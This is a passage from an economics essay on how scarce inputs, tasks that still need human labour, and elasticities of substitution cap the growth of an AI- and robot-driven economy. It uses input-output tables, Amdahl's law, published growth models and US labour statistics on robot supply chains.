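|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 70% |
| 3.6 | 1.25 million | 1.25 million | 70% |
| 5 | 3.3 million | 2.4 million | 32% |
| 10 | 110 million | 5.4 million | 9% |
| 20 | 120 billion | 8.3 million | 2% |

The limit is not visible in the early growth figures. Two years before it binds, the economy is using only a quarter of the available parts, and one year before, half. An observer who had seen three and a half years of 70 percent growth might reasonably expect that rate to continue through the fourth year.

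If only 5 percent of machines wore out each year, the plateau would be 20 million. Production can still be high at the lower plateau of 10 million machines, which is a hundred times the original stock. Most of these machines are no longer needed for making other machines, so they can make anything that doesn't require the missing part.

If outsiders increase their supply every year, the machine stock eventually grows at the same rate as the supply. Suppose supply starts at a million parts a year and rises by 20 percent annually. It starts to limit growth after about five years, when there are 3.4 million machines, and growth then declines from 70 percent towards 20 percent. The stock eventually doubles every three and a half years instead of every year. The quality of the economy's own machines does not affect this final rate, as long as they could otherwise have grown faster than 20 percent.

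A part that is hard to make slows growth much less than one that cannot be reproduced. Suppose the economy can produce the part, but the equipment for it costs as much as the equipment for everything else in the machine. Growth falls from 70 to 30 percent a year, and the stock doubles every 2.3 years for as long as raw materials last. Proponents of rapid growth are right that an expensive input need not stop it. But if no one can expand the supply of an input, they have to argue that the economy can find a way to do without it or to get more.

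### How the limit can loosen

The steel economy has one recipe for each product, and that recipe always includes the outside part, but real manufacturers can change a design. Von Neumann's model allows for this by letting the economy choose among several processes, while Binder's tables give each industry only one.

Suppose engineers can build a machine without the part, but it works only 60 percent as fast. An economy of such machines would install 48 new ones a year for every 100 in service, and lose 10 to wear. It would grow by 38 percent a year and double in about 1.8 years. Even a much worse substitute can therefore support fast compounding growth. Similarly, in Binder's solar calculation for a whole economy, giving up fossil fuels reduces the growth rate by almost half, but the economy continues to expand.

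Some substitutes have much smaller drawbacks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that aluminium conducts 61 percent as well as copper for the same cross-section. An aluminium conductor therefore needs 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to match copper, but it weighs half as much. Motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large, and most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Rare-earth magnets are harder to replace, because ferrite magnets, which need no rare earths, provide roughly a tenth as much magnetic energy for the same volume.

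Using less of the part helps for a shorter time than eliminating it. If a redesign halves the number of parts per machine, the plateau doubles to 20 million, but growth reaches the limit only one year later than it would have otherwise. To sustain 70 percent growth with a fixed supply, engineers would have to halve the parts per machine again every year. More generally, the long-run growth rate is the rate at which supply grows plus the rate at which use per machine falls.

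The economy could also stockpile parts, rather than use each one in the year it arrives as assumed so far. During the first 3.6 years, outsiders could deliver 3.6 million parts, but the steel economy needs only 1.3 million of them. If it stores the rest, it can keep growing at 70 percent for two more years, to about 5 million machines. Growth then drops immediately to 10 percent when the stockpile runs out, whereas without storage it would slow gradually. The number of machines still levels off at 10 million, because a stockpile doesn't increase the yearly supply of parts.

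The model also treats worn-out equipment as lost. If the economy recovered the part from every scrapped machine, replacements would need no new parts and the stock could grow by a million machines a year indefinitely. The stock would then not plateau, but its growth would be linear, so the percentage growth rate would still fall towards zero. Recycling is least useful when growth is fastest, because few machines are old enough to scrap. At 70 percent growth, scrapped machines could supply at most one-eighth of the parts that new ones need. Similarly, Binder notes that nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so recycling could not supply enough to double the world's equipment.

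Higher prices can increase the supply, which the example holds fixed at any price. Buyers can pay much more for a part that makes up little of a machine's cost. If a $30,000 machine needs a $10 part, paying $1,000 for it would raise the machine's cost by only about 3 percent. Such a price would give outsiders a strong reason to build new plants and engineers a strong reason to redesign the machine to work without the part. But one round of new plants, like a single redesign, only raises the plateau. Sustained growth requires suppliers who can keep expanding year after year, and their own workers and equipment may limit them.

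Higher prices do little to increase the supply of by-products. Almost all cobalt comes from copper and nickel mines, whose operators have little reason to dig more ore just for its cobalt. An input-output table with one product per industry would treat cobalt as if miners could expand its output separately. For cobalt, substitution is likely to matter more than price, since cobalt-free batteries already have a large market share.

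### What 400 industries can hide

The table groups an economy's millions of products into four hundred industries. Suppose makers sell a million machines a year at $30,000 each, and each machine contains the $10 part. Sales of the part total $10 million, or 0.03 percent of the $30 billion in machine sales. If the part belongs to a broad electronics industry, the table shows only that machine makers buy electronics and that electronics makers buy copper, plastics and equipment. All of those inputs can expand, so the calculation gives 70 percent growth forever, even though the true long-run rate is zero.

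Several features of the US calculation make such an omission more likely. The 2017 tables have no established robot industry, so Binder builds a recipe for robots from a weighted average of machinery, electronics, motor vehicles and electrical equipment. That recipe has no separate entry for strain-wave gears, which come close to limiting humanoid production. The tables also represent a closed economy, so an imported good, such as a magnet from China, counts as something American industry can make by its average recipe rather than as a missing input.

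The calculation is least detailed on equipment. The government reports capital stocks for only about 70 industries, and Binder gives each of the 398 the same capital per dollar of output as the larger industry it belongs to. In the calculation, a chip plant therefore has the same equipment per dollar of output as electronics as a whole. Capital per unit of output determines the growth rate, so the growth estimate rests on less detail than the number of industries suggests.

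Binder finds that coarse tables make growth look slower. With 45 industries, the US rate is 0.54 a year, about 11 percent lower than the 0.61 he gets with 398. He attributes the difference to averaging industries that need little capital with others that need a lot. However, the two calculations also use different data on capital stocks and on what new capital consists of, so averaging may explain only part of the difference. Averaging can also make growth look too fast if a fast-growing economy relies mostly on the products within an industry that need a lot of capital.

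According to Binder, Leontief used his method in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Steel is a bulk material with thousands of uses, so errors in the estimates of how much each use requires tend to cancel out, which doesn't happen for a specialised part with one use and a few makers.

Finer input-output tables would not be enough to find every such part. Even with its own row, the outside part would look like any other product made with materials, energy and equipment, because the table records what went into last year's output, not whether anyone can make more. The analyst has to know about the part and add the limit by hand. Binder's tests come closest to this in mining, where he raises the capital needed per tonne and recalculates growth. That method suits an input that gets more expensive, but a part that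 outside suppliers can't make more of needs a separate limit on its quantity.

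## How far output can grow while some tasks still need people

A task that machines cannot do limits growth in much the same way as a part they cannot make. But automation frees people from other work, and some of them may be able to do the remaining task, so a labour shortage can take longer to appear than a shortage of parts.

The basic arithmetic comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued that adding processors speeds up a program only so far, because some steps have to run one after another. If a program takes 100 minutes and processors cannot share 5 of them, those 5 minutes remain however many processors there are, and the program runs at most 20 times as fast. More generally, if a share *f* of the work stays as it was and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

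1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

which approaches 1/*f* as *s* grows. This is Amdahl's law.

Amdahl's law can be applied to production by replacing computing time with hours of human work per unit of output. If a robot needs 100 hours of human work along its whole supply chain and machines take over 95 of them, the same workforce has enough hours for 20 times as many robots. If the automated tasks still need a tenth of their old hours for repairs and checks, the workforce can support only 6.9 times as many. These figures are upper limits, not forecasts, because machines, materials and energy also have to grow by the same factor.

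### One task in 20

Binder claims that output could grow 20-fold with one task in 20 left to people, because workers freed from the automated tasks can move to the remaining one. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has five. Machines that take over 19 of the tasks free 95 people. If all 95 move to the last task, 100 people do what five did before, and output can rise 20-fold before the economy needs more workers.

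This assumes that every freed worker can do the twentieth task as well as the original five. If only half of them can, 52.5 workers are available and output can rise 10.5-fold. If a tenth can, output can rise 2.9-fold. If none can, output cannot rise beyond what the original five workers support, even though machines do 95 percent of the tasks. Most of the 20-fold gain therefore depends on moving workers to the remaining task. The training, location and pay issues this raises are discussed in a later section.

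The limit is twentyfold only if the one task in 20 left to people used to take one-twentieth of all working hours. If it took 20 percent, the limit is fivefold. But Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, which would leave people with tasks that take fewer hours than average. They base this on Moravec's paradox, since work that is slow and laborious for people is often easy for machines. Nobody has yet tested the assumption directly.

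The limit on output growth also depends on the starting date. Jones and Tonetti estimate that by 2023 machines were already doing 81 percent of the tasks in the US private business sector. If people ended up with 5 percent of all the sector's tasks, they would still be doing about a quarter of what they do now, and output could rise only 3.8-fold from today's level. Binder's 20-fold increase requires automating 95 percent of the work that people still do.

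But a growing industry can hire from outside. If the whole supply chain for machines employed a tenth of the workforce, and everyone else could join it, the limit would be 200-fold instead of 20-fold. In general, the labour limit on output is the number of human hours available divided by the hours needed per unit.

While output is compounding, a much higher ceiling takes only a little longer to reach. Growing 20-fold takes 4.3 doublings and growing 100-fold takes 6.6. At 1.2 years per doubling, Binder's estimate for plants in emergency operation, the economy would reach these limits after about five and eight years. Cutting the residual share from 5 percent to 1 percent adds less than three years of fast growth.

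### When more of one task can make up for less of another

The analysis so far assumes that each unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task. This is the case where the elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero. The elasticity measures how much producers change the proportions of two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is 0.5 and one task becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to another, producers use about 5 percent less of it relative to the other.

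If σ is below one, every task is essential, and a fixed amount of any one task limits output, however much the others grow. If σ is one or higher, output can grow without limit even if the amount of one task stays fixed.

The ceiling for σ below one follows from the standard formula for output with equally important tasks:

*Y* = (average of *y*^(−(1−σ)/σ) over all tasks)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Here *y* is the amount of each task. At the start every *y* is 1, so *Y* is also 1. Now let machines do unlimited amounts of the tasks they can do. Because the inner exponent is negative, the terms for those tasks fall to zero. Only the share *f* that people do is left, and if people do an amount *l* of each, output is

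*Y* = *l* × *f*^(−σ/(1−σ))

If workers cannot move, *l* stays at 1 and the ceiling is *f*^(−σ/(1−σ)). If they all move and spread evenly over the remaining tasks, *l* rises to 1/*f* and the ceiling becomes *f*^(−1/(1−σ)). The table gives both, as multiples of the original output:

| Share of tasks left to people | σ near 0, workers stay | σ near 0, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.5, workers move |
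|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 5 (2.3 doublings) | 5 | 25 (4.6 doublings) |
| 5% | 1 | 20 (4.3 doublings) | 20 | 400 (8.6 doublings) |
| 1% | 1 | 100 (6.6 doublings) | 100 | 10,000 (13.3 doublings) |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 (10 doublings) | 1,000 | 1 million (20 doublings) |

With σ near zero and workers free to move to the remaining tasks, the formula reduces to Amdahl's 1/*f*. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3. At that value, with a residual share of 5 percent, output can rise to at most 3.6 times its original level if workers stay where they are and 72 times if they move. The formula they give for infinite automation of 95 percent of tasks produces the lower figure, but their model would give the higher one if people had been doing those tasks and all of them moved.

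At the 400-fold ceiling, each unit of output uses only one-twentieth as much human labor for every remaining human task as it did at the start. A robot that once needed two hours of hand wiring would have to be built with six minutes of it, with extra machine work making up the difference.

The machine work required grows faster than output. With σ at 0.5 and a residual share of 5 percent, reaching 200-fold output, half of the ceiling, requires machines to do 380 times the original amount of every automated task. Reaching 360-fold output requires about 3,400 times the original amount, so each unit of output takes nearly ten times as much automated work as it did originally. Having to build so much more equipment per unit of output would slow an economy's growth long before it reached its labour ceiling.

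When σ is exactly one, output has no ceiling, and the human tasks only reduce the growth rate. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* works out this case for an economy in which computers do the cognitive work and people do the physical work. The growth rate of output is the average of the growth rates of the two kinds of work, weighted by their shares of income. If machine work grew by 70 percent a year and human work, with a 5 percent share, did not grow at all, output would grow by 66.5 percent a year indefinitely. With σ at 0.5, the same economy would eventually stop growing.

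### The pace at the ceiling

Once every available worker is doing a task that still needs people, labour limits growth just as a part supplied from outside would. If each unit needs inputs in fixed proportions, output can grow only as fast as the workforce grows plus the rate at which human hours per unit fall. For example, if the workforce grows by 1 percent a year and hours per unit fall by 5 percent a year, output can grow by about 6 percent a year and double about every 12 years.

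An economy therefore has to keep automating while it expands. The steel economy of the previous section could grow by 70 percent a year if machines did everything. Suppose instead that each unit of output still needs 5 percent of the original labour hours, and that all workers can move to the tasks that still need people. If automation then stops, the economy reaches its ceiling after 4.3 years and stops growing. If engineers keep cutting hours per unit by 20 percent a year, it reaches the ceiling after six years, with 66 times the original output, and then grows by 20 percent a year. If they cut hours per unit by 50 percent a year, the 70 percent growth lasts for 15 years and multiplies output about 36,000 times.

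Binder's reassurance depends on this continued progress, but he does not estimate how fast it would happen. The first 20-fold expansion would provide far more machines and AI to automate the remaining tasks, but those would be the tasks that earlier efforts had failed to automate.

Some substitution between tasks speeds up growth at the ceiling. If people hand over a fraction *x* of their remaining tasks to machines each year, this adds *x*/(1 − σ) to annual growth, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.3, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year adds 1.43 percentage points of growth.

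The history of the US economy roughly fits this formula. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the private business sector has automated 1.7 percent of its remaining human tasks each year since 1950, which should have raised output per unit of labour by about 2.4 percent a year. The closest measure in their data, labour-augmenting productivity, grew by 2.3 percent a year. They also calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, but the machines themselves had kept improving, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

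The estimate of *x* is the weakest part of this evidence. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. If the true rate was half their estimate, they cannot show that machines improved appreciably faster than people did. The result is less sensitive to σ. With σ lowered to 0.1, at least 57 percent of productivity growth still depends on new automation.

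### Simulations with capped or delayed automation

Several models combine a labour ceiling with a description of how automation proceeds. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies a model that Davidson published in 2023. In Davidson's model, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far, and a large enough system can do every task. The modified version caps this share, and automation stops permanently once AI reaches the cap. Double-digit growth starts in 2037 or 2038 in every run except those with the two lowest caps.

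| Most tasks AI can ever do | How long double-digit growth lasts | Peak yearly growth of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Without end | 85% |
| 99% | 63 years | 81% |
| 95% | 47 years | 71% |
| 90% | 34 years | 60% |
| 80% | 14 years | 44% |
| 60% | 10 years | 23% |
| 40% | 5 years | 12% |
| 20% | Never starts | 6% |

The cap has little effect on peak growth until it leaves a large share of the work to people, but it has a large effect on how long fast growth lasts. This matches the ceiling arithmetic, although the simulated economies grow further than fixed proportions would allow. At 10 percent a year or more, output grows at least 88-fold in 47 years, over four times the 20-fold limit for a 95 percent cap. The extra growth must come from substitution between tasks or from people and machines becoming more productive.

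In a separate set of runs, AI can eventually do every task, but some tasks need far more computing power than others. When no tasks need this extra computing power, growth in these runs peaks at 109 percent, so the results are not directly comparable with those in the table. If the hardest 10 percent of tasks need a thousand times more computing power than the rest, growth peaks at 59 percent and full automation comes six years after double-digit growth begins. If they need a billion times more, the peak is almost the same, at 60 percent, but that gap grows to 15 years. If half of all tasks need a billion times more, the peak falls to 37 percent and the gap grows to 41 years.

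These results depend on Davidson's assumption that more computing power leads directly to automation, which is more plausible for office work than for robots. A commenter on the post points out that car makers took a long time to introduce robots, whereas an office that uses AI can switch to a better model with a software update. According to the post, the cap exists because laws and customers' preferences will protect some jobs, such as those of judges, politicians and doormen, but few jobs of that kind are needed to make steel or motors.

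Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a larger model with the same basic link between computing power and automation. Users choose how easily tasks substitute for one another, how much it costs to expand the stock of equipment quickly, and whether an input such as land is fixed. An imaginary planner then decides how much to invest in AI, computing and other capital.

*GATE* has two settings for displaced workers, which match the two cases in the table of ceilings. In the first, they all move smoothly into the remaining tasks, and in the second, they leave the workforce permanently. Epoch left out the cases in between because the model would have to assign workers to tasks partly by when each task was expected to be automated. With fixed proportions and a 5 percent residual share, output can grow at most 20-fold in the first setting and not at all in the second, so most of the plausible range lies between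 them. *GATE* also doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, which limits its use for a supply chain where manual tasks may be the last to be automated.

### Three answers for the same third of the economy

Economists and AI researchers have estimated how much output would grow if AI did all cognitive work and people did the rest. Their estimates range from a gain of less than 20% to a more than tenfold increase.

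The higher figures come from a 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett for Epoch AI. He used the language model GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34 percent of them remotely. He then assumed that AI supplied 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work as people do now, and that half of the displaced workers moved to other tasks. Under these assumptions, output doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows more than tenfold if σ is 10.

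The ceiling formula gives nearly the same result for the lower case. With 66 percent of tasks left to people and σ at 0.5, the limit is 1.5 times the original output if no displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, 1.9 times if half of them do, and 2.3 times if all of them do.

Barnett thinks the higher case is more likely, mainly because of the pandemic. In the first half of 2020, roughly a third of American workers switched to remote work, while output fell by about 9 percent. He fits his model to data from 2008 onwards and gets a σ of 12.9, but warns readers not to trust that number. He also cites estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other, which suggest a true value of around 4. He takes his σ of 0.5 from studies of how consumers substitute between food and other goods, and regards it as a pessimistic lower bound.

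The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high σ. Many people did the same tasks from a different place, which shows that those tasks could be done remotely, but not that unlimited design work could replace assembly. The tasks that moved online were probably the easiest to do remotely, and government spending also supported output. Barnett acknowledges that people may already have been able to do far more work remotely than his 34 percent figure suggests.

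A published reply to Barnett shows that even if a σ of 10 is correct now, σ might not stay that high. It describes an economy with two kinds of firm, both of which use remote and on-site work in nearly fixed proportions. Customers can switch easily between the firms' products, so the economy's overall σ starts at about 10. As remote work becomes abundant, production shifts towards the firms that use more of it, until those firms run short of on-site work as well. The overall σ then falls below one. In one version, output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level.

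Jones and Tonetti give the lowest estimate. They suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up half of all paid work and about a third of GDP. If σ is 0.3 and workers don't move to other tasks, output rises by less than a fifth. By the same calculation, infinite software would raise output by only about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, because software makes up about 2 percent of GDP.

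All of these calculations compare one level of output with another, and none includes robots that build more robots. They show how far cognitive automation alone would raise output before the shortage of physical work became the main limit. If σ is 0.5 or lower, that increase is not much more than one doubling.

### Why the growth forecasts differ

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each group takes essential tasks that AI cannot yet do. Part of the disagreement is about the size of σ, but if σ lies between 0 and 0.5, the speed of automation matters more. For a given rate of automation, raising σ from 0 to 0.5 doubles automation's contribution to growth at the ceiling. Automating 20 percent of the remaining human tasks each year instead of 2 percent raises that contribution tenfold.

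Jones and Tonetti compare a slow and a fast scenario for machine progress. In the slow one, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in American business as a whole. By 2060 incomes are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where they have outpaced people by 9.5 points a year. Growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040 in the March 2026 version of the paper. Jones's slides from a talk about a month later, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show it reaching 13 percent.

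In Jones and Tonetti's model, as in the capped simulations, a small share of tasks that people must always do makes hardly any difference at first. When that share is 3 percent, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve at a task. In the slow scenario, however, it takes about 75 years for that path to look any different from one that leads to full automation. The dispute about the next few decades therefore stems more from how soon machines take over most tasks than from whether they ever take over the last few.

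Critics who expect faster growth doubt that the historical trend will continue. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, reports that the latest work puts σ at 0.2. It argues that σ stops mattering once the scarcest inputs are no longer human, and predicts that robots will match a typical worker by around 2030 and that the economy will be growing at least 30 percent a year by 2040. For an economy at its labour ceiling, that growth would require machines to take over roughly a fifth of the remaining human tasks every year, ten times the historical rate.

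Bayesian Investor is right that if no tasks need people, labour doesn't limit output, whatever the value of σ. The case for reaching that point by 2030 is much weaker. It relies on extending a trend in the length of computer-based tasks that AI can complete to physical work, and on two research projects on robot dexterity. Those projects make faster progress in robotics plausible, but they don't show how soon robots will handle the rare and awkward jobs in a mine or a chemical plant.

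Even if σ is low, high prices for the remaining tasks create a strong incentive to automate them. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) calls a task a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless people or machines do ever more of it, or an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. Restrepo assumes that computers can do every task at some finite cost, running machines where the work is physical. As everything else expands, a bottleneck task that only people do becomes valuable enough to justify paying for the computers. All bottlenecks are therefore eventually automated, and output then grows as fast as computing resources do.

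This does not show when the last bottleneck will be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* has a numerical example in which physical work needs ten million times as much computing as cognitive work. If computing resources grow by 22 percent a year, computers can take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. If computing resources doubled every year, the waits would be about 3 and 27 years. The computing requirements are rough guesses, so the example mainly shows that work needing a finite amount of computing can still take a long time to automate.

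The remaining disagreement is about which tasks belong in the calculation. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may be needed for decades in work such as caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a business deal and playing professional sport. Expanding a robot industry might require rewiring and negotiation, but would not require the others. Restrepo suggests that hospitality, customer support and the arts may be supplementary work that growth does not depend on, while energy, logistics and infrastructure upkeep are likely bottlenecks. GDP includes all of this work. The residual share for the whole economy could therefore be much higher than the share for making machines, if machine production can expand separately from the services that people consume.

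### Does the same elasticity apply to making machines?

Jones and Tonetti base their σ of 0.3 on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. One review of that literature argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent studies find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits for σ, because firms in the studies could also shift tasks from people to machines. They add that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 percent since 2000, despite huge increases in computing power. This is what one would expect if computing cannot easily replace other inputs.

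Both kinds of evidence cover whole sectors or the whole economy, so they reflect substitution by consumers, who can buy fewer haircuts and more televisions, as well as by factories. A factory that builds one model of robot can substitute much less. If the design calls for a wiring harness, more welding won't make up for a missing one.

Estimates for the materials and parts that firms buy are closer to this case. In a widely used model of the US economy, the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi set the elasticity of substitution at 0.001 between different purchased inputs and at 0.9 between the products that consumers buy from different industries. These values are uncertain, but they suggest that an average for the whole economy overstates how easily a machine maker can replace one necessary step with more of another.

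For a given design, the columns of the table with σ near zero are therefore safer to use. A residual share of 5 percent then allows at most 20-fold growth from the existing workforce, not 400-fold. Engineers can still change the design, for example by replacing flexible wires with rigid conductors that a machine can install, but this lowers *f* because it removes human hours from the product. Counting the same redesign as both a lower *f* and a higher σ would overstate the possible growth.

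Manufacturers can also change which machines they build. Suppose half of the machines in an economy take nine hours of human work each to build and the other half take one hour, for an average of five. If the simpler machines can do all the same jobs equally well, switching to them raises the labour ceiling fivefold without any new automation. If it takes two simple machines to replace one complex machine, the gain falls to 2.5-fold, and the economy has to build more equipment for the same output. Whether manufacturers can switch depends on the particular machines and the jobs they do, so it can't be inferred from an elasticity for the whole economy.

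## Where human labour sits in the supply chain for robots and factories

A labour ceiling depends on how many hours of human work go into each unit of output, and most of those hours are worked outside the factory that ships the product. A robot's direct labour is the work of assembling it. Its embodied labour also includes all the work of making its parts, the metal in them and the power used to melt that metal, back to the mining of the ore. Automating only the assembly line could therefore reduce direct labour to zero while hardly changing embodied labour.

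### Adding up the hours

Input-output tables make it possible to add up all this work. Let *l* list the hours of work that each industry needs per unit of its output, and let *A* be the table of what each industry uses up, as before. The embodied labour in a unit of each product is then

*v* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹

The second factor, called the Leontief inverse, gives how much each industry must produce in total for one unit to reach the buyer. It equals *I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …, where the terms represent the product itself, its inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

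An imaginary industrial robot has a supply chain of three industries:

| To make | Hours of work | Parts used up | Metal used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One robot | 10 | 50 | 150 kg |
| One part | 1 | none | 5 kg |
| 100 kg of metal | 7 | 2 | none |

Making parts takes metal, and producing metal wears out parts, so the labour embodied in the two must be calculated together. Each part embodies 1.5 hours of work, and 100 kilograms of metal embodies 10 hours. The robot therefore embodies 100 hours, with 10 in assembly, 75 in its parts and 15 in the metal that goes straight into it.

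Of these 100 hours of labour, 10 are worked in the assembly plant, 59 at the parts makers and 31 at the metal producers. An assembly plant with 100 workers therefore depends on 900 others at its suppliers. Automating all of the assembly would raise the labour ceiling by only 11 percent, whereas automating the work at the parts makers would multiply it by 2.4.

### Why growth takes more people per robot

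The formula leaves out the work of replacing and adding equipment. With the earlier tables for wear (*D*) and equipment (*K*), embodied labour becomes

*v* = *l*(*I* − *A* − *D* − *gK*)⁻¹

which rises with the growth rate *g*. For a simple case, suppose that robots and equipment each take 100 hours of work per unit, that producing one unit a year requires 1.25 units of equipment, and that a tenth of the equipment wears out each year:

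| Growth per year | Share of output that is equipment | Hours of work per robot left for other uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 114 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 160 |
| 40% | 62.5% | 267 |
| 60% | 87.5% | 800 |
| 70% | 100% | No robots left over |

Each machine still takes 100 hours to build. But the faster the economy grows, the larger the share of their time workers spend building machines that make other machines, and the fewer robots are left for other uses. The ceiling on total output doesn't change, so this extra labour matters mainly to people who want robots for purposes other than growth.

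### Jobs per million dollars

The official US source for such calculations is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*. Each column gives the jobs that $1 million of production in one industry supports across all industries. The Bureau withdrew the tables in February 2026 because of an error in the underlying data. It planned to publish replacements with its next projections, *Employment Projections* (2026), which came out on August 27.

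The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, used an older edition to estimate jobs per $1 million of final demand in 179 industries. The first two columns of figures below come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Appendix Table A2*, and the last two are own calculations from them:

| Industry | Direct jobs | Supplier jobs | Total | Suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal ore mining | 1.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 76% |
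| Iron and steel mills | 0.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 86% |
| Foundries | 4.0 | 4.3 | 8.3 | 52% |
| Machine shops, screws and turned parts | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 46% |
| Chips and other electronic components | 3.0 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 48% |
| Industrial machinery | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Metalworking machinery | 4.4 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 52% |
| Motor vehicle parts | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 | 68% |
| Motor vehicles | 0.5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 90% |
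| Construction | 5.5 | 4.8 | 10.3 | 47% |
| Trucking | 5.0 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 52% |
| Repair of industrial machinery | 3.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 63% |

Car makers and builders differ elevenfold in direct jobs but only about twofold in total jobs. Nine-tenths of the labour in car making is outside the car plants, so counting only the people in the plants makes the industry look almost fully automated.

The supplier figures include an allowance for replacing worn-out buildings and equipment, which the Bureau's tables leave out. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, the estimate treats all the income of an industry's capital owners as spending on new capital, 40 percent on construction and 60 percent on equipment. This overstates replacement, because part of that income is profit. The estimate would be more accurate for an economy that reinvested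 all its profits, but it covers only one round of replacement. It includes the people who build a new machine tool, but not those who replace the toolmaker's own equipment.

With the same 40–60 split between construction and industrial machinery, $1 million of new factory capacity requires about 8.4 jobs (own calculation), 60 percent more than $1 million of cars.

The tables have no row for robots. If humanoids required as much labour per dollar as cars or industrial machinery, producing 10 million a year at $30,000 each would employ 1.6 to 2.2 million people (own calculation). Denain and Rivière estimate that the assembly plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 permanent staff, which is only 2 to 8 percent of this total.

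These figures are useful only as rough proportions. Dividing each industry's 2025 employment by its output, using Bureau of Labor Statistics data, gives 0.8 direct jobs per $1 million of output for steel mills and 4.8 for construction, close to the older figures. For machinery repair it gives 6.5, about twice the older figure. The two sets of figures use different years and prices.

### From the mine to the assembly line

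Mining employs few people relative to its importance. In 2025, US metal mines employed 45,000 people, and quarries and other non-metal mines employed 104,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. These workers drill, blast, drive and repair vehicles, and decide where to dig next. If metal mining grew tenfold with no gain in productivity, it would need about 450,000 people, which is fewer than the number who make car parts today.

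Steel mills employed 85,000 people. Large furnaces and rolling lines do most of the physical work, while people monitor the process and keep the equipment running. Foundries, which cast metal into shapes, employed 101,000 people to produce about a quarter as much value. One reason is that each casting comes out slightly different. Workers still grind off the excess metal by hand because robots with fixed programs cannot handle the variation, according to *The Manufacturing of the Future Won’t Be Human-Shaped*, Policy Gradients' essay on industrial robots.

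Parts makers use much more labour. Machine shops employed 257,000 people for an output of $36 billion. That is about seven jobs per $1 million, more than eight times as many as in steel mills (own calculation). Many shops make small batches, so someone has to set up the machine, load it and measure the result for each new order. Vehicle parts suppliers employed 525,000 people, compared with 286,000 in vehicle assembly. Some vehicle parts, such as wiring harnesses, are still made almost entirely by hand.

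In chip plants, machines already handle the silicon wafers, because people would damage or contaminate them. Yet the industry that makes chips and other electronic components employed 379,000 people and has about six times as many direct jobs per dollar as car making. Many of these workers are presumably engineers and technicians who keep the process within its limits, but this can't be confirmed from totals for a whole industry.

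Robots are best established in assembly, where they do repetitive jobs such as placing identical panels on identical car frames. The closest existing example of robots building robots is a set of factories owned by the Japanese manufacturer FANUC, where robots assemble other robots with little supervision. According to Policy Gradients, these robots' motions vary very little, and people would have to reprogram them after any change in the production process. The high automation of FANUC's assembly floor is also weak evidence of how much human labour goes into making the gears, motors and castings that arrive there.

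Trucking employed 1.5 million people and warehousing 1.9 million, together nearly twelve times as many as vehicle assembly. Much of this work is delivering goods to shops and households, so an industry that mainly supplied itself would need less of it. Companies have begun using humanoids to move containers in warehouses, one of the few jobs that current models can do well enough.

### Building, starting and repairing factories

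The labour of building factories seems minor when factories last for decades, but it becomes a large part of total labour when the number of factories grows quickly. Suppose each factory takes 1,000 worker-years to build and start up and needs 1,000 operators, and 5 percent of factories are replaced each year. There are then 50 builders for every 1,000 operators if the number of factories is constant, and 750 if it grows by 70 percent a year. Automating every operator's job would remove 95 percent of the labour in the first case but only 57 percent in the second.

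US construction employed 8.3 million people in 2025, about two-thirds as many as all of manufacturing. Electrical contractors had 1.1 million workers, nearly four times as many as vehicle assembly plants, and plumbing, heating and air-conditioning contractors had 1.3 million. These figures cover work on homes and shops as well as factories, including repairs, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not break down the trades by type of building.

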